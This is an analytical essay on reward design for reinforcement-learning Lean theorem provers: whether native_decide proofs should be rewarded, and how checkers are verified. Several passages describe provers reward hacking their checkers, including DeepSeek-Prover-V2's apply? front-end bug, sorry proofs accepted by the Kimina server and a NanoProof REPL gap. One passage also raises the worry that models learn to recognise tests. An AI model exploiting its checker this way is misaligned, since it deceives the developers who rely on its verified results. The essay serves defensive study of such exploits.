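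## What a training pipeline should reward

Anyone who doubts a published native_decide proof can check its axiom list and decline to count it. In training, however, a native_decide proof has already changed the model by the time a person sees it, if anyone does. Developers therefore have to decide in advance whether to reward proofs that rely on compiled code.

### Eight attempts at one theorem

Many neural provers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same theorem. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, describe groups of 32 attempts, each with a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly the next update makes the attempt's text more or less likely. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give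 the formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model, but that doesn't affect the comparison here.

Suppose a prover makes a group of eight attempts at the theorem about numbers with three divisors. Two prove it with native_decide, one uses the argument about squares of primes and needs only the kernel to check it, and five fail.

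If every proof that Lean accepts earns 1, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484, so each of the three accepted proofs has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 ≈ 1.29. Under the kernel-only rule, just one attempt earns 1. The mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331, so the kernel proof has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 ≈ 2.65.

| Attempts | Advantage if every accepted proof earns 1 | Advantage under the kernel-only rule |
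|---|---|---|
| Two native_decide proofs | +1.29 each | −0.38 each |
| One kernel proof | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Five failures | −0.77 each | −0.38 each |

The permissive rule reinforces all three proofs equally, including the two that use native_decide. The kernel-only rule reinforces the kernel proof about twice as strongly and treats the two that use native_decide as failures.

These differences add up over many steps. Suppose the permissive rule has moved the model toward native_decide, and a later group contains six compiled proofs, one kernel proof and one failure. The kernel proof's advantage is now only 0.38. Once all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so the theorem no longer changes the model, and the model may never learn the argument about primes.

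The kernel-only rule penalizes native_decide more as the model improves. If six attempts in a group pass the kernel, one uses native_decide and one fails, the compiled proof has an advantage of −1.73. But the rule penalizes native_decide only on theorems for which the model sometimes finds a kernel proof. In a group with two compiled proofs and six failures, every reward is 0, so the model learns nothing. The main drawback of the rule is that when a computation is too long for the kernel and nobody has a shorter argument, the model gets no credit for recognizing that a program can do it.

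The rule can also change which theorems the model practices on. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a training set that excludes theorems the model already proved in more than a quarter of its attempts. Such a filter would drop a theorem that native_decide proves almost every time if those proofs count, but might keep it under the kernel-only rule because the model would succeed less often.

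A developer could compromise by giving compiled proofs half the reward. In the original group, the kernel proof would then have an advantage of 2.12 and the compiled proofs 0.71. But halving the reward has no effect when the group has no kernel proof, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. With two compiled proofs and six failures, each compiled proof has an advantage of 1.73 whether its reward is 1 or 0.5. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports an experiment with a related reward, which depended on how automated a proof's tactics were. That reward did slightly worse than a plain reward for success, which had raised a small Kimina model's score from 63.1 to 68.4 percent.

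Other reward schemes can strengthen the effect of native_decide. Kim and Yun add a second advantage to the first token of each tactic, so that the model learns more about which tactic to choose. In the group of eight, their formula would give the first token of native_decide a total advantage of about +1.92 under the permissive rule and −0.55 under the kernel-only rule.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a small prover whose reward is minus the depth of the proof, which favors short proofs. Once the prover has found a one-tactic proof of a theorem, it attempts that theorem less often, since no shorter proof exists. If such a system accepted native_decide, the tactic would earn the best possible reward wherever it worked, and the model would then practice less on those theorems.

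### What published pipelines check

Papers about provers usually describe the reward in a sentence or two and rarely mention axioms. Xin and colleagues write only that a proof earns 1 if Lean verifies it. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) adds that its developers ignored warnings as long as the proof compiled and passed verification. Lean reports an ordinary `sorry` as a warning, so a pipeline that ignores warnings needs a separate test for missing proofs.

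Many pipelines use Lean's REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that keeps Lean running, accepts pieces of code and returns Lean's messages. The Kimina Lean Server runs a pool of REPL processes to check many proofs at once. It rejects a proof only for errors or sorry. Kimina-Prover's developers apparently accepted proofs that rely on compiled code, at least when they counted solved problems.

The server's defaults matter beyond Kimina because other groups use it. *AXLE* (2026), a technical report on Axiom's proof-checking service, describes the Kimina server as aimed at fast verification in reinforcement learning. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) presents a prover built around an extended version of the server. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a different system, despite the similar name. Its rule on native_decide is harder to infer because the files released as its miniF2F proofs contain only statements.

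ByteDance's Seed-Prover uses a checker called LooKeng, also built on the REPL. Its developers added a stricter check of the final proof and protection against false successes from `apply?`, the tactic behind DeepSeek's faulty proofs. Both sample proofs in the paper end with `#print axioms`, but the paper doesn't explain whether the reward depends on the output.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) keeps LooKeng and changes the reward to 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. A footnote to its 2025 Putnam competition results says the prover did not use native_decide there, and calls the tactic unsafe. The paper's description of training mentions no such restriction. The developers may have applied one without reporting it, so a reader can't tell whether the model learned to avoid the tactic or the developers excluded it only from the competition.

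Harmonic's Aristotle writes each proof it finds into a self-contained file and runs Lean on it to look for kernel errors and list the axioms, according to *Aristotle* (2025). Its Olympiad solutions still contained native_decide, so the check apparently allowed the compiler axioms.

| System | Checker | Lean version | Axioms in the description of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Lean 4 | 4.9.0 | not mentioned |
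| *Seed-Prover* | LooKeng | 4.14.0 | not mentioned |
| *Seed-Prover 1.5* | LooKeng | 4.22.0 | not mentioned, but no native_decide on Putnam 2025 |
| Kim and Yun | REPL, 15-second limit | 4.9.0-rc1 | not mentioned |
| Kripner and Straka | REPL with extra kernel checks | 4.27.0 | not mentioned |

All these versions predate the redesign in Lean 4.29, so compiled runs appear in them under the old axiom names.

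If proofs that use native_decide count, a short time limit also gives them an advantage over slow kernel computations. Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per attempt and found that 5 gave the worst results and 15 the best overall balance. They suspect that a moderate limit helps because it rewards shorter, more efficient proofs. But DeepSeek's kernel proof about numbers with three divisors takes minutes to check, so it would have earned no reward under any of these limits.

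### How provers learned to exploit their checkers

A reward that relies on Lean's messages alone can accept a proof that the kernel never checked, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shows. The tactic apply? searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal. If it doesn't find a complete proof, it suggests possible steps and leaves a sorry. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the model had learned to combine apply? with a jump between levels of Lean's hierarchy of types. In Lean 4.9.0, this combination triggered a bug in the front end, the part of Lean that processes source text before the kernel sees it. Lean didn't report the sorry, didn't add the theorem to its list of known results, and never sent the proof to the kernel.

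DeepSeek had apparently checked its proofs only through the REPL, which saw no problem. Rute went through the checks that might have caught the error:

| Check | DeepSeek's faulty proof in Lean 4.9.0 | A native_decide proof |
|---|---|---|
| REPL messages | accepts it | accepts it |
| Building the project | accepts it | accepts it |
| #print axioms, with only the standard three allowed | rejects it, because the theorem doesn't exist | rejects it |
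| lean4checker alone | accepts it, because there is nothing to check | rejects it up to Lean 4.28, can accept it from 4.29 |
| Comparison with a trusted statement | rejects it | accepts it unless it also checks axioms |

The last column follows from how native_decide works and is not from Rute's list. The axiom check is the only check in the table that stops both kinds of proof in every version.

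The bug didn't involve native_decide, but the incentive was the same. GasStationManager commented in Rute's thread that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit it finds, because from its point of view it is writing correct proofs. Rute pointed out elsewhere that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the model's reasoning, and that it might have treated the apply? line as an ordinary step.

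Newer Lean versions didn't end the problem for pipelines that only scan for sorry. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* tested the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 PutnamBench problems in Lean 4.15.0, with the Kimina server as the judge. Some accepted proofs depended on sorryAx, which showed up only in #print axioms. Removing these proofs reduced the number of solved problems from 18 to 10 with 128 attempts per problem, and from 44 to 25 with a search method that used the server's verdicts to decide where to look next. The researchers don't attribute the larger number of false successes to the search, but without the axiom check the method's score would have been far too high.

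In NanoProof, Kripner and Straka found a different gap in the REPL's tactic mode, which runs a proof one step at a time. The REPL originally didn't have the kernel check what each step contributed, and the prover exploited this to get 12 incorrect proofs accepted on miniF2F's validation problems. One was for a theorem whose answer, x = 47/24, is correct, so reading the list of solved theorems would not have revealed the error.

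An April 2025 update to the REPL closed the gap by checking the whole proof after each step, but it rejected some valid proofs that split into branches. Kripner and Straka instead check only the terms each new step adds, which also takes less time on long proofs. They recheck every finished proof as an ordinary Lean file outside the REPL.

### Turning native_decide off by default

A developer could follow Kim Morrison's advice and turn native_decide off by default by adding an instruction to the model's prompt, which takes almost no effort. But if a proof that uses native_decide still earns the reward, training encourages the model to ignore the instruction.

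It is more reliable to make the kernel-only rule a default condition for earning the reward. The axiom check adds one command to a file that Lean has to process anyway, so it probably takes little compute compared with the proof itself. A missing theorem must also count as a failure, as the `apply?` case shows. Developers can still allow compiled runs for a particular set of problems, but they have to do so on purpose.

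Details of the software can undermine the default. Axiom has used its AXLE service for training AI models and for its Putnam results. When the service's check tool began reporting disallowed axioms as warnings, a training script that checked only for errors would have started rewarding proofs that used them, even though the script itself hadn't changed.

When GasStationManager found the eleven Kimina proofs, they felt conflicted about native_decide but thought it might be reasonable to allow it from the start of training, as long as developers understood the risks. For small counts like the one they examined, allowing it does little harm to the truth of the results. It does more harm to what the model learns, because training then rewards running the count as much as giving a mathematical argument.

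### Fast checks and strict checks

Checking which axioms a proof uses doesn't protect against everything a model might write. According to The Lean Language Reference, code that runs during checking can add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. Replaying the stored proofs with lean4checker catches that. A determined attacker could also change how Lean reads the theorem's statement, or tamper with the computer that runs the check.

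SafeVerify covers part of this. In May 2025 Rute wanted Lean experts to review it and make it fast enough for regular use. He also wanted Lean's developers to maintain a stricter checker that combined lean4checker with SafeVerify's checks of the statement and axioms.

Lean's comparator now does most of what Rute asked for. A trusted person writes a challenge file with the theorem statements and a sorry for each proof, and the model submits a solution file. The Lean Language Reference describes the steps:

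1. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which prevents its code from affecting the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the finished proofs and leaves the sandbox.
3. It confirms that the statements, and all definitions they use, match the challenge.
4. It has one or more kernels check the proofs. With the option --paranoid, it uses several independently written ones.
5. It rejects any axiom outside the permitted list.

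Running comparator on every attempt in training could be expensive, because most pipelines already spend a lot on checking.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long checking usually takes. On 10,000 proofs in Lean 4.15.0, with 64 Lean processes running at once, the Kimina server averaged 0.164 seconds per proof and the paper's own pipeline 0.179. Each proof therefore occupied a process for about ten seconds. Kimina-Prover Preview used 640 processor cores for verification during training. Because checking was slow on a shared university cluster, the paper proposes using a learned model on graphics processors to evaluate some candidates. This saves time but reintroduces an evaluator whose errors a prover might learn to exploit.

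*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that comparator took 155 seconds on a project with ten main theorems and 7,384 lines of Lean. Xin and colleagues used batches of 512 attempts, each of which would take about 84 seconds at the Kimina server's speed. If comparator took 155 seconds on every attempt, the same 64 processes would need more than 20 minutes per batch. This overstates the difference, since a competition proof is much shorter than that project, but it explains why developers want a faster check inside the training loop.

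Rute proposed using the fast check in training and the strict one for reported results. He also wanted developers to run the strict check periodically during training to find errors in the fast one. GasStationManager preferred using the safest possible check from the start, because fixing a problem after a long training run wastes the computation already done.

Their disagreement depends on how often a model gets past the fast check. Rute thought a small, carefully inspected checker would leave so little to attack that exploits would become rare. GasStationManager expected a permanent arms race. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 partly support GasStationManager's view, because they affected even strict checks. The optimization project ran comparator on Lean 4.32.0 with only the default kernel, and that release contained the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Nobody has reason to doubt the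 project's theorems, but the same setup would not have stopped a model that knew the exploit.

A pipeline can discard failures with the fast check and run the strict one only on attempts it is about to reward. In the group of eight, three attempts pass the REPL, and the axiom check then leaves one for comparator. On hard theorems, where few attempts succeed, the strict check adds little to the total compute. The developers could save more compute by running comparator on a random sample of successes, provided they stop training and investigate whenever it rejects one.

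### Statements that should have no proof

GasStationManager suggested a test that doesn't require knowing how the checker might fail. Developers would put false statements into the training set, and if the model "proves" one, the checker has a flaw. In a variant, they would include a statement and its negation and check whether the model proves both.

Rute remembered that competitions for automated theorem provers begin with a similar test of soundness. He expected it to work less well for language models, which may not try to prove an obviously false statement but might attempt a more plausible one. A good test for native_decide would therefore be a false statement that looks like an ordinary exercise and that a model could prove only with an exploit, such as the claim that exactly 12 numbers below 1000 have three divisors.

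The test detects exploits but not excessive use of native_decide. A model could use native_decide for every finite question and still pass, provided the compiled code ran correctly, because it would never prove anything false.

GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that proves a false statement and continue with the others, they may select for models that recognize the tests and use exploits elsewhere. GasStationManager didn't know whether this was realistic. When a model proves a false statement, it seems safer to repair the checker and return to a version of the model from before the exploit. Giving the model a negative reward for that one proof would leave the flaw in place for thousands of other theorems.

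Seed-Prover already has most of what the second variant needs. For the hardest problems, it generates thousands of conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one, and LooKeng can write the negation of a statement automatically. If the system ever proved both a statement and its negation, its developers would know the checker was at fault. The paper doesn't report using the results to look for such contradictions.

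A second language model could also look for suspicious proofs. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof to o3 and Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean, and both identified the `apply?` line as a problem. But Thomas Zhu found that o3 reported errors that didn't exist and that Opus missed some real ones. Both models also rejected DeepSeek's valid proof about numbers with three divisors, so their verdicts are more useful for choosing which proofs a person should inspect than as a reward.

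### Users who rely on the compiled program

GasStationManager objected to rewarding only what the kernel can check. Some users want guarantees about programs they will run, so they have to trust the compiler anyway. For them, a rule that ignores compiled code leaves out part of what they care about.

As the objection says, a kernel proof isn't enough for these users, because it leaves the compiler unverified. But rewarding native_decide doesn't verify the compiler either. With Irving's 64-bit subtraction bug, a pipeline that accepted native_decide would have rewarded a proof of the wrong answer.

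A reward for verified software could instead require a kernel proof about the definition, then test the compiled program against the kernel on inputs small enough for both. The pipeline would treat any disagreement as a bug to report, not as a success for the model. For fixed-width arithmetic, where kernel proofs are often impractical, developers could make an exception for bv_decide, provided they rerun its computation in a clean file. The exception would give the model credit for work that needs compiled code without letting it write the program that decides whether it succeeds.

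These users would also benefit most from a more reliable compiler. Cameron Zwarich planned to address the native_decide bugs that were likely to come up in training with Mathlib before turning to deliberate attacks. Rute said that developers already fixed incorrect uses of implemented_by as soon as anyone found them.

Zwarich's order makes sense for ordinary users, who are more likely to run into a wrong array function than to write a program that reads Lean's internal counter. The distinction is less clear in training. Without any deliberate attack on Lean, DeepSeek's model learned a combination of apply? and type levels that an honest author would hardly ever write. With enough attempts, a model could find a trick that Zwarich put near the end of the list.

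Fixes also reach training slowly. Kim and Yun's 2026 experiments used Lean 4.9.0-rc1, from the same release series Xin and colleagues used two years earlier. Their model could still exploit any compiler bugs in that version that later releases had fixed. Refusing to reward proofs that rely on compiled code protects a group from those bugs even if it doesn't upgrade Lean, and from compiler bugs nobody has found yet.
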